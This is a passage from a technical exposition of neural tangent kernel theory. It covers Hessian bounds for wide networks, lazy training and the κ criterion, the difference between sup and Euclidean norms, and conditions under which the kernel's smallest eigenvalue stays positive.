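Suppose instead that the output depended on a single neuron, so that b had one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The largest entry and the length of b would both be 1, and the Hessian would be as large as that neuron's curvature, no matter how wide the network was. Greater width makes the Hessian smaller only when the output depends on many neurons to a similar degree.

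(When Liu and colleagues apply this inequality to the two-layer network with a single-number input, they print the second derivative of αₖ as σ′(wₖx)x where σ″(wₖx)x² is meant, and the slip carries over into the next line. The conclusion stands, because σ″ is bounded as well, and their direct calculation of H has the correct entries.)

The result does not depend on the NTK parameterisation. In the older convention, the kernel and the Hessian are both m times larger, so the ratio of the Hessian to the kernel still falls like 1/√m.

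### Deep networks

In a deep network the weights of one layer affect every layer above it, so the Hessian is no longer diagonal. Liu and colleagues divide it into blocks, one for each pair of layers, and bound its norm by the sum of the blocks' norms. Let b⁽ˡ⁾ be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations of hidden layer l. Each block for a pair of hidden layers is a sum of products, each containing one second derivative of a layer, several first derivatives of layers, and one of the vectors b⁽ˡ⁾. The inequality from the two-layer case bounds each product by the largest entry of b⁽ˡ⁾ times the sizes of the other factors. The blocks for the output weights contain an explicit factor 1/√m instead.

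We still need to show that, throughout the ball, the other factors stay bounded and the largest entry of each b⁽ˡ⁾ is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

The other factors depend mainly on the weight matrices W divided by √m. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−m/2), an initial weight matrix has spectral norm at most 3√m, and moving the parameters a distance R increases the norm by at most R. After division by √m, the norm is at most 3 + R/√m, which does not grow with the width.

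The largest entry is harder to estimate. Backpropagation computes these vectors from the output downwards. It multiplies each entry of b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ by the slope σ′ of the corresponding neuron, applies Wᵀ, and divides by √m. At initialisation each entry of b⁽ˡ⁾ is a sum of m random terms, and its typical size is the length of b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ divided by √m. The largest of the m entries is somewhat bigger than a typical one, which is why the logarithms appear. For example, the largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 4 in absolute value.

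Liu and colleagues bound how far b⁽ˡ⁾ can move from its value at initialisation. At the last hidden layer, b⁽ˡ⁾ equals the output weights divided by √m, so it moves by at most R/√m in Euclidean length. Working down from there, they show that the movement is of order 1/√m, up to logarithms, at every layer. No single entry can change by more than the whole vector does, so the largest entry remains of order 1/√m.

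The theorem applies to networks with a linear output layer and smooth activations. For any fixed R, with high probability over the initial weights, ‖H‖ is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, at every point of the ball. Together with the bound on the kernel, this proves that the kernel becomes constant in the ball as all the layers widen together.

In their optimisation paper, Liu and colleagues bound ‖H‖ by a quantity of order R^(3L)/√m, up to logarithms, for a network with L hidden layers and radius R. With three hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies this bound by 512. The exponent is probably larger than necessary for very wide networks. In the steps above, R enters the weight matrices only as R/√m, and the movement of b⁽ˡ⁾ is proportional to R. As long as R stays below √m, the resulting bound grows no faster than a depth-dependent constant times 1 + R.

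The theorem also covers convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each hidden layer holds several filtered copies of the image, called channels, and the width is the number of channels. A convolution connects only nearby pixels, but it connects every channel to every channel of the next layer. Liu and colleagues write it as a sum of K ordinary matrix multiplications, each applied to a shifted copy of the image, where K is the filter size. The filter and image sizes do not grow with the width, so they affect only the constants.

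A residual network adds each layer's input to its output. This adds an identity matrix to the layer's first derivative and doesn't change its second derivatives. The vector b⁽ˡ⁾ becomes the sum of b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ and the usual backpropagated term, and the largest entry of each of these two terms is of order 1/√m. Since the argument treats one layer at a time, it also covers networks that mix fully connected, convolutional and residual layers.

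If the layers have different widths, m in the theorem is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. A network with hidden layers of 10,000, 100 and 10,000 neurons gets the same guarantee as a network of width 100. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the Hessian, so a network that violates the theorem's conditions may still have a small Hessian. Liu and colleagues therefore prove separately that the Hessian does not vanish in certain networks with a one-neuron layer or a non-linear output.

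Another NeurIPS reviewer thought the proofs were correct but objected that much of the submission by Liu and colleagues was already known, and saw it as largely a summary of the existing literature. According to the reviewer, *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), by Arora, Du and colleagues, had already proved the theorem for fully connected networks and its extensions to other architectures. After reading the response from Liu and colleagues, the reviewer no longer objected to publication on this ground, but still urged them to acknowledge earlier papers that reach the same conclusion by different proofs. The objection concerns credit for the conclusion that wide networks behave like kernel methods, and does not affect the explanation based on the size of the Hessian.

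### Many weak sub-models

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of Wide Neural Networks Is an Emerging Property*, asked whether any of this is specific to neural networks. They consider a model put together from m smaller models g₁, …, g_m:

f(w; x) = (1/s(m)) Σᵢ vᵢ gᵢ(wᵢ; x).

Each sub-model has its own parameters wᵢ, each vᵢ is +1 or −1, and s(m) is a scaling factor that keeps the output of order 1. The sub-models can have any form, as long as their second derivatives are bounded by some number B. The quadratic term of the Taylor expansion is then a sum of separate terms, one for each sub-model, and within distance R of the starting point it satisfies

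|½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀)| ≤ (B/(2s(m))) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ,₀‖² ≤ BR²/(2s(m)).

Finally, since the sub-models share no parameters, their squared movements add up to the squared movement of the whole model by Pythagoras' theorem. With random signs vᵢ, s(m) is of order √m and the quadratic term vanishes as m grows. If the vᵢ are drawn from a normal distribution instead, the bound gains a factor of log m.

Liu and colleagues also assume that no sub-model dominates, meaning that the median size of the sub-models' outputs is at least a fixed fraction of the largest. This allows s(m) to grow. If one sub-model supplied nearly all of the output, dividing by √m would make the output vanish as m grows, and keeping the output of order 1 would also preserve that sub-model's curvature.

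The two-layer network is an example, with each neuron as a sub-model. Deep networks are harder to analyze because neurons in the same layer share all the weights below them. Liu and colleagues show that these neurons still behave almost independently. Two neurons in the same layer combine the activations below them using independent random weight vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is typically about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. The two neurons' gradients with respect to the shared weights are therefore also nearly perpendicular. In tests on small networks trained on 20 photographs, the average absolute cosine between neuron gradients fell steadily towards zero as the width grew.

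The proof then goes up the network by induction. Suppose that the inputs to the neurons of layer l (their values before the activation function) are already linear in the parameters within the ball. Each neuron's activation is then a function of a single quantity, the distance moved along one fixed direction nᵢ. All of its curvature lies along nᵢ, so its second-order contribution is at most (B/2)((w − w₀)·nᵢ)². Because the directions nᵢ are perpendicular in the limit, the squares ((w − w₀)·nᵢ)² add up to at most ‖w − w₀‖², just as they did for separate sub-models. The inputs to layer l + 1 therefore have a quadratic term of at most

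(BR²/(2√m)) · maxᵢ |Wᵢ|,

where the Wᵢ are the initial weights connecting layer l to the neuron in question. For normally distributed weights the maximum grows only logarithmically with m, so the next layer is linear in the limit too. (The theorem as printed has R in place of R², but the two inequalities before it give R².)

This proof gives a weaker result than the Hessian bound. It takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, as Jacot and colleagues did. The order matters because a wide layer has many pairs of neurons, and small overlaps between all the pairs could add up. If the layer below becomes infinitely wide first, every overlap disappears before the number of neurons grows. The induction also assumes an activation that never takes the same value twice, which again excludes ReLU. But the argument makes it easier to see which architectures should behave the same way. Liu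 and colleagues extend it to DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.

### Classification losses

Belkin warns that cross-entropy eventually drives the weights out of any fixed ball, which limits how far the Hessian bound applies to classification. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which the weights stay inside a fixed ball. It starts from the same Hessian bound, stated as (log m)^c/√m for a constant c that depends only on the architecture. It treats softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into class probabilities, as part of the loss, so the network keeps the linear output layer that the bound requires.

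One of their conditions is a penalty for moving away from the initial parameters. Training minimises C(w) + ½γ‖w − w₀‖², where C is the cross-entropy and γ is a positive number. Under gradient flow this total never rises above its starting value C(w₀), and cross-entropy is never negative. At every time t, therefore,

‖w(t) − w₀‖ ≤ √(2C(w₀)/γ).

With high probability, the starting loss is below a fixed number at every large width, so the parameters stay in a ball of fixed radius however long training lasts. Plenk and colleagues prove that the network then stays within a constant times (log m)^c/√m of its linearised model at all training times and for all inputs in a bounded region.

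The penalty is unnecessary if the training labels give every class a positive probability. Label smoothing, a common technique, does this by replacing a label such as "certainly a cat" with a high probability for cat and small probabilities for the other classes. The cross-entropy then has its minimum at finite differences between the outputs, so training can minimize it without pushing the weights to infinity. Adding the same number to all the outputs leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so for the standard cross-entropy Plenk and colleagues prove the approximation for the predicted probabilities instead of the raw outputs.

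## Is the kernel constant because the weights barely move?

Many accounts of wide networks attribute the constant kernel to how little the weights change. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the parameters of a very wide network "barely move" from their initial values, and training becomes kernel regression with a fixed tangent kernel. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the same reason for replacing a network with its linearisation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that the weights change negligibly, that these changes still add up to a large change in the output, and that the training dynamics are linear "as a result".

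Liu and colleagues argue that the kernel stays constant because the network has almost no curvature over the distance the parameters move, not because the weights barely move. Each weight does move very little, but the parameter vector as a whole moves a distance that does not shrink with the width.

### What lazy training means

The small-movement explanation is usually called "lazy training", a term from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018). The paper compares the optimisation paths of a model and its linearisation, starting from the same parameters. The two paths are always close at the beginning, and training is lazy if they stay close until it stops.

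Other papers use the word "lazy" differently. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) connects it to individual weights, which converge to their initial values as the width grows. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines lazy learning as learning with a constant tangent kernel. Under that definition, it is circular to say the kernel is constant because training is lazy.

Chizat and colleagues derive a criterion for laziness from a single small gradient step. Let f(w) be the vector of outputs on the training inputs, so that f(w) − y is the residual r. Let Df be the matrix of its first derivatives (the matrix J of the first section) and D²f its second derivatives. A step of size η moves the parameters by a distance η‖∇L‖. It lowers the loss by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L, and it changes Df by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖·‖D²f‖/‖Df‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before Df changes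 much, so the second fraction has to be much smaller than the first. For the squared loss, L is ½‖r‖² and ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖Df‖·‖r‖. The second fraction divided by the first is then half of

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖².

We can read κ as a product of two ratios. The first, ‖r‖/‖Df‖, is roughly how far the parameters would have to move to remove the error if the model were linear. The second, ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖, is the fraction by which the gradient can change per unit of distance. So κ estimates the fraction by which the gradient changes over the distance the parameters have to move in training.

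A small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary. When the toy model ux + v² starts at (0, 0) with the single example x = 1 and label 1, gradient flow never moves v, so the model follows the same path as its linearisation. But κ is 2, because the error and the gradient's length are both 1 and the second derivative in v is 2.

### Making a smooth model lazy

Suppose we multiply a model's output by a number α. Its first and second derivatives both grow by the factor α, and κ becomes

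κ = (1/α) · ‖αf(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖².

If the model's output is zero at the start, the initial error is ‖y‖ for every α, so κ falls as 1/α. This holds for essentially any smooth model, whatever its number of parameters.

The toy model shows the effect. We start it at (0, ½) and subtract its starting output of ¼, which gives α(ux + v² − ¼). With the same single example, κ is exactly 1/α. Solving the gradient flow gives the following.

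| Output factor α | κ | Distance moved | Relative change in K(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | +135% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.069 | +10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0071 | +1% |

With one training example, α changes the speed of gradient flow but not the curve it follows. Training stops where ux + v² − ¼ reaches 1/α, so a larger α stops it earlier on the same curve. In this model, the kernel hardly changes because the parameters hardly move, which is the popular explanation.

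The zero starting output is essential. Without the subtraction, the model starts at α/4, and for large α training has to bring ux + v² down from ¼ to almost zero. This distance does not shrink as α grows, and κ tends to ¼ instead of 0. The kernel falls by 21% at α = 100 and by nearly 22% in the limit.

Chizat and colleagues prove the general result for gradient flow over a fixed training time, with the loss divided by α² to keep the speed of training comparable. If the starting output is zero, the distance the parameters move and the gap between the outputs of the model and its linearisation are both of order 1/α. For the squared loss, they also show that after a time equivalent to N gradient steps, the gap is at most N²κ times the starting error, if κ is calculated from bounds on the derivatives near w₀ instead of their values at w₀. With κ = 0.01, this bound is as large as the starting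 error after ten steps and is no longer useful. They remove the dependence on time for strongly convex losses, such as the squared loss, when Df(w₀) has full row rank and α is large enough.

One common way to get a zero starting output is to subtract the initial function, as above. Another is to create the neurons in identical pairs with opposite output weights, so that each pair's outputs cancel at the start but not after training.

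Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the output factor matters even when the width is fixed. They trained a ReLU network with 200 neurons and output factor α/200 to match the outputs of a network with three neurons. With α = 0.1, the weights grew a lot and turned towards the directions of the three target neurons. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell.

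### The weights have to move a fixed distance

Jacot and colleagues proved a constant kernel for networks whose outputs do not start at zero and are not scaled by a growing factor beyond what the parameterisation already contains. Liu and colleagues argue that small weight movement does not explain the constant kernel in these networks, because the movement is not small in the relevant sense.

When gradient descent trains a two-layer network with m neurons, each weight moves by order 1/√m. The squared movements add up to order m × 1/m = 1, so the vector of all the weights moves a distance of order 1. Jacot and colleagues had already remarked that the small changes in the hidden activations are collectively significant, and that this is how the lower layers learn.

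The distance can't be much smaller if the network is to fit its labels. Let w* be parameters at which the network reproduces the label y at input x, and let G be the greatest length of the gradient ∇f(w; x) at any w. The output changes by at most G per unit of distance, so

|y − f(w₀; x)| ≤ G · ‖w* − w₀‖,

and therefore

‖w* − w₀‖ ≥ |f(w₀; x) − y| / G.

For the two-layer tanh network with fixed output weights, G is at most ‖x‖ because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. If the input has length 1 and the initial error is 1, the weights must therefore move a distance of at least 1 to remove the error, at any width. The gradient at initialisation has length about 0.68, so the actual distance is about 1.5. If every neuron moves equally far, each moves about 0.015 at width 10,000 and 0.0015 at width one million.

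For a thousand neurons and images of 28 by 28 pixels, the initial weight vector has length about 885, so a movement of 1.5 is less than 0.2% of that. But the error of the linearised model depends on the Euclidean distance from w₀, not on that distance as a fraction of ‖w₀‖. The distance stays at order 1 as the width grows, so the error can vanish only if H does.

### The error factor and the curvature factor

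Liu and colleagues write κ as the product of an error factor, ‖f(w₀) − y‖, and a curvature factor, ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖². With the NTK parameterisation, the starting outputs and the labels are both of order 1, so the error factor doesn't shrink with width, but the curvature factor does. For the tanh network and a single input of length 1, the curvature factor is at most about 1.7/√m, using the numbers from the previous section. With a starting error of 1 and a width of 10,000, κ is at most about 0.017.

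They contrast this with the rescaled model, for which one can also write

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y/α‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖².

In this form, the curvature factor is the same as in the original model, and a large α makes κ small by shrinking the error factor. Rescaling the model is then the same as dividing the labels by α. Liu and colleagues object that people don't do this in practice, and that training on the shrunken labels generally leads to a different solution.

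This contrast depends partly on where we put the factor α. If we leave the labels unscaled and use the derivatives of αf, the curvature factor is the one that shrinks. The NTK network is also a rescaled model with α = √m, since it is √m times the network with output factor 1/m. This is what Chizat and colleagues mean when they attribute lazy training to a choice of scaling that is often implicit.

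The theorem about rescaling a fixed model doesn't cover the NTK network, because the network inside the rescaling changes with the width m. Its gradient shrinks like 1/√m while the scale α grows like √m. The two effects cancel, so the weights travel a distance of order 1 instead of order 1/α.

For two-layer networks, Chizat and colleagues use a different argument, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It takes a sum of m neurons with independent random parameters, each with mean output zero, and multiplies the sum by an output factor s. There are three estimates:

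- The starting output has size of order s√m, because random terms partly cancel.
- The squared gradient has size of order s²m, because every neuron contributes to it.
- The second derivative has size at most of order s, because the neurons share no parameters and only the most curved one counts.

Putting these into κ gives

(s√m + ‖y‖) · s/(s²m) = 1/√m + ‖y‖/(sm),

up to constants. With s = 1/√m, both terms are of order 1/√m. The starting output need not be zero, and the small κ comes from the difference between a sum over neurons and a maximum over neurons, which is also Liu and colleagues' explanation. On two-layer networks the two papers therefore agree about the mathematics.

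Very wide networks in the NTK parameterisation follow the path of their linearisation, so lazy training is still a correct description of them and κ is still a useful test for it. Chizat and colleagues state that they do not deny this behaviour in wide networks. But the popular inference from small weight changes to a constant kernel is weak.

### Movement and curvature in two norms

A calculation in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Hao Zhu, 2026) shows how easily this inference goes wrong. (Hao Zhu is not the Zhu who co-authored with Liu and Belkin.) The paper contains a machine-checked convergence proof for two-layer networks, and such a proof must specify which norm measures the parameters.

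Zhu's network trains both the output weights aⱼ and the first-layer weights wⱼ. Its sup norm is the largest change in any single aⱼ or wⱼ. Consider a change in which every aⱼ increases by 1 and every wⱼ moves by the unit vector x/‖x‖. In the sup norm this change has size 1. The mixed second derivative in this direction is

(2/√m) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) ‖x‖.

The formula leaves out the biases. When all the first-layer weights are zero, σ′ is 1 for tanh, and the sum is 2√m‖x‖. The Hessian's norm in the sup norm therefore grows like √m. The same change has Euclidean length √(2m), so dividing the second derivative by the squared length, 2m, gives ‖x‖/√m, which shrinks with the width. Zhu proves a matching Euclidean upper bound of order 1/√m.

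Both norms give the same answer if we measure the movement and the curvature in the same norm. The table shows two ways to bound the linearised model's error for the step in the previous section, which moves each of 10,000 neurons by 0.01 in a tanh network with fixed output weights.

| Norm | Size of the step | Norm of the Hessian, at most | ½ × Hessian × step² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 0.0077 | 0.0038 |
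| Sup norm over neurons | 0.01 | 77 | 0.0038 |

The weights barely move in the sup norm, but the curvature in that norm is huge, while in the Euclidean norm the weights move a fixed distance and the curvature is tiny. An error bound that combined the sup-norm movement with the Euclidean curvature would be ten thousand times too small.

Zhu concludes that a Taylor expansion in the sup norm cannot give an error of order 1/√m, because √m times a movement of order 1 is of order √m. But the same paper proves that each neuron moves by order 1/√m, which gives an error of order √m × (1/√m)² = 1/√m. The Lean files contain an older version of the linearisation bound that assumes a Hessian of order 1/√m in the sup norm. Lean can verify this conditional result, but no network meets the condition with a constant independent of width near points where σ′ is not zero, and Zhu no longer relies on it.

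A correct proof can therefore use the fact that individual neurons move little. In the tanh network with fixed output weights, K(x, x) is ‖x‖² times the average of σ′(wⱼ·x)² over the neurons. If no neuron moves by more than δ, each term σ′(wⱼ·x)² changes by at most 2Bδ‖x‖, and so does the average, where B is the largest value of |σ″|. With δ of order 1/√m, the kernel is constant in the limit. Zhu's convergence proof bounds the kernel's change this way.

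Liu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that small changes in individual parameters cannot explain the constant kernel. But the explanation also depends on the network's structure, here a kernel that averages over neurons. If the same network's output passes through a non-linear function, the same weight movements leave the kernel far from constant at every width.

### Scaling the weights and scaling the output

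How far the weights move also depends on the units in which we measure them. In the older convention, known as LeCun initialisation, every weight is 1/√m times its value in the NTK parameterisation. With a step size m times smaller, training passes through exactly the same functions, but the whole weight vector moves √m times less, a Euclidean distance of only order 1/√m. The relative change in the kernel is the same as before, so the popular explanation sounds more convincing in this convention only because the units have changed. The kernel and the Hessian are both m times larger, but this factor cancels in κ, so κ doesn't depend on the convention.

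A factor on the output does not cancel in this way. If 1/m replaces 1/√m in the two-layer tanh network, the gradient's length is at most ‖x‖/√m. For an input of length 1 and an error of 1, the lower bound on the movement becomes √m. Since there are m neurons, a typical neuron must move by order 1, which is enough to change its slope σ′ substantially. As Simon and colleagues explain, the weights must change more to compensate for the smaller factor.

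The table gives orders of magnitude at width 10,000 for three output factors, leaving out constants.

| Output factor | Distance moved by all weights | Movement per neuron | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1/m^(3/4) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/m | 100 | 1 | 1 |

By Chizat and colleagues' estimate, κ tends to zero, though possibly slowly, if the output factor s is chosen so that sm goes to infinity. With s = 1/m^(3/4), κ is still about 0.03 at a width of one million. With s = 1/m, κ does not shrink as the width grows. Training then converges to a different infinite-width limit, the mean-field limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the population of neurons moves.

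Chizat and colleagues tested the factors 1/√m and 1/m on ReLU networks with 100-dimensional inputs, again with a three-neuron network as the target. As the width grew, the test error increased with the factor 1/√m but stayed fairly close to zero with 1/m.

Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, extends this picture to networks with more than one hidden layer, using a three-layer network without activation functions. The derivation requires that the output changes at a rate independent of the width, that every layer's update helps to reduce the loss, and that no layer is effectively frozen. Once the size of the hidden activations is fixed, the only free choice is how far the vector of hidden activations moves in a step. Karkada lets this distance grow like m^r. At r = 0, the NTK case, the vector moves by order 1 while its length is of order √m. At r = ½, it moves by order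 √m, the same order as its length. This is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, in which hidden representations change during training even at infinite width.

In the two-layer network, an output factor of 1/m^(r + ½) gives the same scaling, so the rows of the table correspond to r = 0, ¼ and ½. In the infinite-width limit, training is lazy for every r below ½ but not at r = ½. At finite width, the behaviour changes smoothly as r increases from 0 to ½.

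## When the kernel is non-degenerate at initialisation

Training can fail even with a constant kernel, because a zero eigenvalue leaves part of the residual unchanged. The convergence argument therefore also requires λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K(w₀) at initialisation, to be positive. This eigenvalue depends on the training inputs, the architecture and the random starting parameters, but not on the labels.

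### What a zero eigenvalue means

Suppose K(w)c = 0 for some vector c of length 1. Since K = JJᵀ, we have ‖Jᵀc‖² = cᵀKc = 0, and so

Σᵢ cᵢ ∇f(w; xᵢ) = 0.

If the kernel is degenerate, the gradients of the network's output at the training inputs are linearly dependent, so their sum weighted by some nonzero vector c is zero. If the residual is a multiple of c, the examples' contributions to the gradient of the loss cancel exactly, and that gradient is zero.

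Liu and colleagues conclude that if the tangent kernel has a zero eigenvalue at w₀, gradient descent from w₀ fails to reduce the loss for at least some labels. Let F be the vector of the network's outputs on the training inputs at w₀, J its Jacobian with respect to the weights, and c a unit eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue zero. If the labels are y = F − c, the residual is c and the loss is ½‖c‖² = ½, but the gradient is Jᵀc = 0, so gradient descent never moves. Replacing c by 10c raises the loss to 50 and leaves the gradient at zero.

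Gradient flow may still fit some labels when the kernel is degenerate at initialisation. For the toy model ux + v² with inputs 1 and −1, the kernel at u = v = 0 has a zero eigenvalue with eigenvector (1, 1). If both labels are 1, the residual lies along this eigenvector and the parameters do not move. If the labels are 1 and −1, the residual is perpendicular to it, and gradient flow raises u to 1 and fits both examples exactly. With labels 1 and 0, gradient flow raises u to ½ and stops at a loss of ¼.

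The kernel matrix in this model has eigenvalues 2 and 8v², so it is degenerate only on the line v = 0. For a general model with P parameters and n training examples, Liu and colleagues expect the set of degenerate points to have P − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. The difference is one dimension in the toy model and 724,001 for a network with 784,000 weights and 60,000 training images. A random starting point should practically never land on such a set. But this estimate comes from counting equations and unknowns, and it assumes that nothing in the network or the data forces the gradients to be linearly dependent.

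### Networks and data that always fail

Duplicated inputs are the simplest case of a degenerate kernel. Two copies of the same input have the same gradient at every w, so the vector c with entries 1 and −1 on the two copies, and 0 elsewhere, is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue zero. If the copies have different labels, no network can fit both. If the labels agree, the two residuals are equal throughout training, so the residual vector has no component along c and the zero eigenvalue does not affect convergence.

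K is also singular at every w when the model has fewer parameters than examples. The matrix J has P columns, so its rank is at most P, and K has at least n − P zero eigenvalues. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, point out that networks in practice have more parameters than examples, though not by an enormous factor. About a million parameters suffice to fit random labels on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and 24 million suffice for 1.2 million images from ImageNet, which is about 20 parameters per image in both cases.

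Having enough parameters does not guarantee a non-degenerate kernel. If a network has a linear activation and no biases, its output is x·β(w) for some vector β(w). The gradient at x is then a combination of the d vectors ∇β₁, …, ∇β_d, with the coordinates of x as coefficients. At most d such gradients can be linearly independent, so the kernel matrix is degenerate whenever n is greater than d, whatever the width or depth. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, its rank is at most 784.

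A polynomial activation raises this limit but doesn't remove it. With σ(u) = u² in the two-layer network with fixed output weights, the infinite-width kernel is 4(x·z)², which is linear in the products of pairs of coordinates of x. There are d(d + 1)/2 distinct products, or 307,720 for these images, so the kernel matrix is degenerate whenever there are more examples than that.

Symmetry can also make gradients dependent. A tanh network without biases satisfies f(w; −x) = −f(w; x), so a training set that contains both x and −x gives two opposite gradients, and the kernel matrix has a zero eigenvalue. The starting distribution matters too. In Zhu's example, every neuron in a tanh network starts with zero weights and zero bias. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the kernel is x·z and has the same problem as the linear network's kernel.

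### Conditions that guarantee a positive eigenvalue

Proofs of non-degeneracy usually begin with the infinite-width kernel at initialisation, which is deterministic. Let K∞ be the matrix of this kernel on the training inputs, and let λ∞ be its smallest eigenvalue.

Du and colleagues prove a simple condition for the two-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer, fixed output weights and no biases: λ∞ is positive if no two training inputs are parallel. The inputs need not have the same length, and nothing else about them matters. In this network an entry of K∞ is xᵢ·xⱼ times the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs, so for any vector c

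cᵀK∞c = E‖S(w)‖², where S(w) = Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢ 1[w·xᵢ ≥ 0].

The bracket is 1 if the neuron with weights w is active on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. If cᵀK∞c is zero, S(w) is zero for almost every w. As w crosses the plane w·xᵢ = 0, the i-th term of S switches between 0 and cᵢxᵢ. No other input is parallel to xᵢ, so the other inputs have different planes, and w can cross at a point that lies on none of them. Every other term is constant near that point, so S jumps by cᵢxᵢ. But S is zero on both sides, so cᵢ must be zero. The same argument applies to every i, so c = 0.

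"Parallel" has to include inputs that point in opposite directions. Six unit inputs in the plane at the corners of a regular hexagon form three opposite pairs. For almost every w, a ReLU neuron is active on exactly one of x and −x, so the terms for x and −x with coefficients 1 and −1 add up to x. If the three inputs with coefficient 1 are 120 degrees apart, they sum to zero, so S(w) is zero and λ∞ is exactly 0, although all six inputs are different. Training the output weights as well still leaves λ∞ at 0, because ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x) = w·x, which also sums to zero over the three pairs. A single opposite pair does not by itself make λ∞ zero for ReLU.

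Jacot and colleagues cover many more activations and any depth. They assume that

- the network has at least one hidden layer,
- the activation is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) and is not a polynomial,
- the inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere,
- every neuron has a trainable bias, multiplied by a fixed positive number β.

Under these conditions λ∞ is positive for any number of inputs in any dimension. The condition on the bias ensures this even when some inputs are opposite. A bias acts like an extra input coordinate with the same positive value for every example, and two different unit vectors are never parallel or opposite once this coordinate is added to both.

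Their proof relies on the layer-by-layer formula for the kernel, in which the matrix for one more layer is a product term plus a matrix Σ with entries E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β². The product term has no negative eigenvalues, so it is enough to show that Σ is positive definite. If Σ is positive definite at one layer, it is also positive definite at the next. For any coefficients c,

cᵀΣc = E[(Σᵢ cᵢ σ(uᵢ))²] + β²(Σᵢ cᵢ)²,

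where the uᵢ are jointly normal. When no uᵢ is a combination of the others and σ is not constant, the expectation vanishes only for c = 0.

This leaves the first hidden layer, where Σ is a function of x·z. Jacot and colleagues expand this function in powers of x·z and apply a classical criterion, under which such a kernel is positive definite on spheres of every dimension exactly when infinitely many even and infinitely many odd powers have positive coefficients. A non-polynomial activation contributes infinitely many powers. The bias shifts the argument of the series, which brings in even powers even if the activation contributes only odd ones, as tanh does. Jacot and colleagues also remark that, for polynomial activations, the limiting kernel of a network with one hidden layer is not positive definite on the sphere for certain input dimensions.

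Zhu cites a related result for networks without biases. If the weights are normally distributed and the activation has a convergent power series but is not a polynomial, as with tanh, the part of the kernel that comes from the first layer is again non-degenerate when no two inputs are parallel. Training the output weights adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to the kernel, which can raise its smallest eigenvalue but not lower it.

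### Two inputs at an angle

Most real datasets contain no two parallel inputs, as Du and colleagues note, so λ∞ is usually positive. But it can be very small. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, and train only the first layer of the ReLU network. A neuron is active on a given input with probability ½, so K₁₁ = K₂₂ = ½. For K₁₂, only the direction of w within the plane of the two inputs matters. Each input activates the neuron for half of these directions, and the two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ out of 2π. Therefore

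K₁₂ = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π).

The eigenvalues of this matrix are ½ + K₁₂, with eigenvector (1, 1), and ½ − K₁₂, with eigenvector (1, −1).

| Angle θ | K₁₂ | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 degrees | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) | 0.482 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 radians | 0.498 | 0.998 | 0.0016 |

With a constant kernel, the sum of the two errors decays at a rate set by the larger eigenvalue, and their difference at a rate set by the smaller one. When the inputs are 0.1 radians apart, the difference decays about 54 times more slowly than the sum. This slow decay matters most if the two inputs have different labels, because the network then has to learn to give them different outputs. If the two errors start out equal, their difference is already zero and the smaller eigenvalue has no effect.

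For small angles the smaller eigenvalue is about θ/(2π), because a fraction θ/π of the neurons are active on one input but not on the other, and these neurons account for most of the difference between the two gradients. With a smooth activation, no neuron switches abruptly, so the gradients differ by an amount proportional to θ and the smaller eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to θ².

The closest pair also limits λ∞ in a larger dataset. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix K is the minimum of cᵀKc over all vectors c of length 1, including the vector with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 on the closest pair and zeros elsewhere. So λ∞ is never larger than the smaller eigenvalue of the 2×2 kernel matrix for that pair. For example, a dataset of a million well-separated images and two near-copies has a λ∞ close to zero.

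### How small the eigenvalue can be

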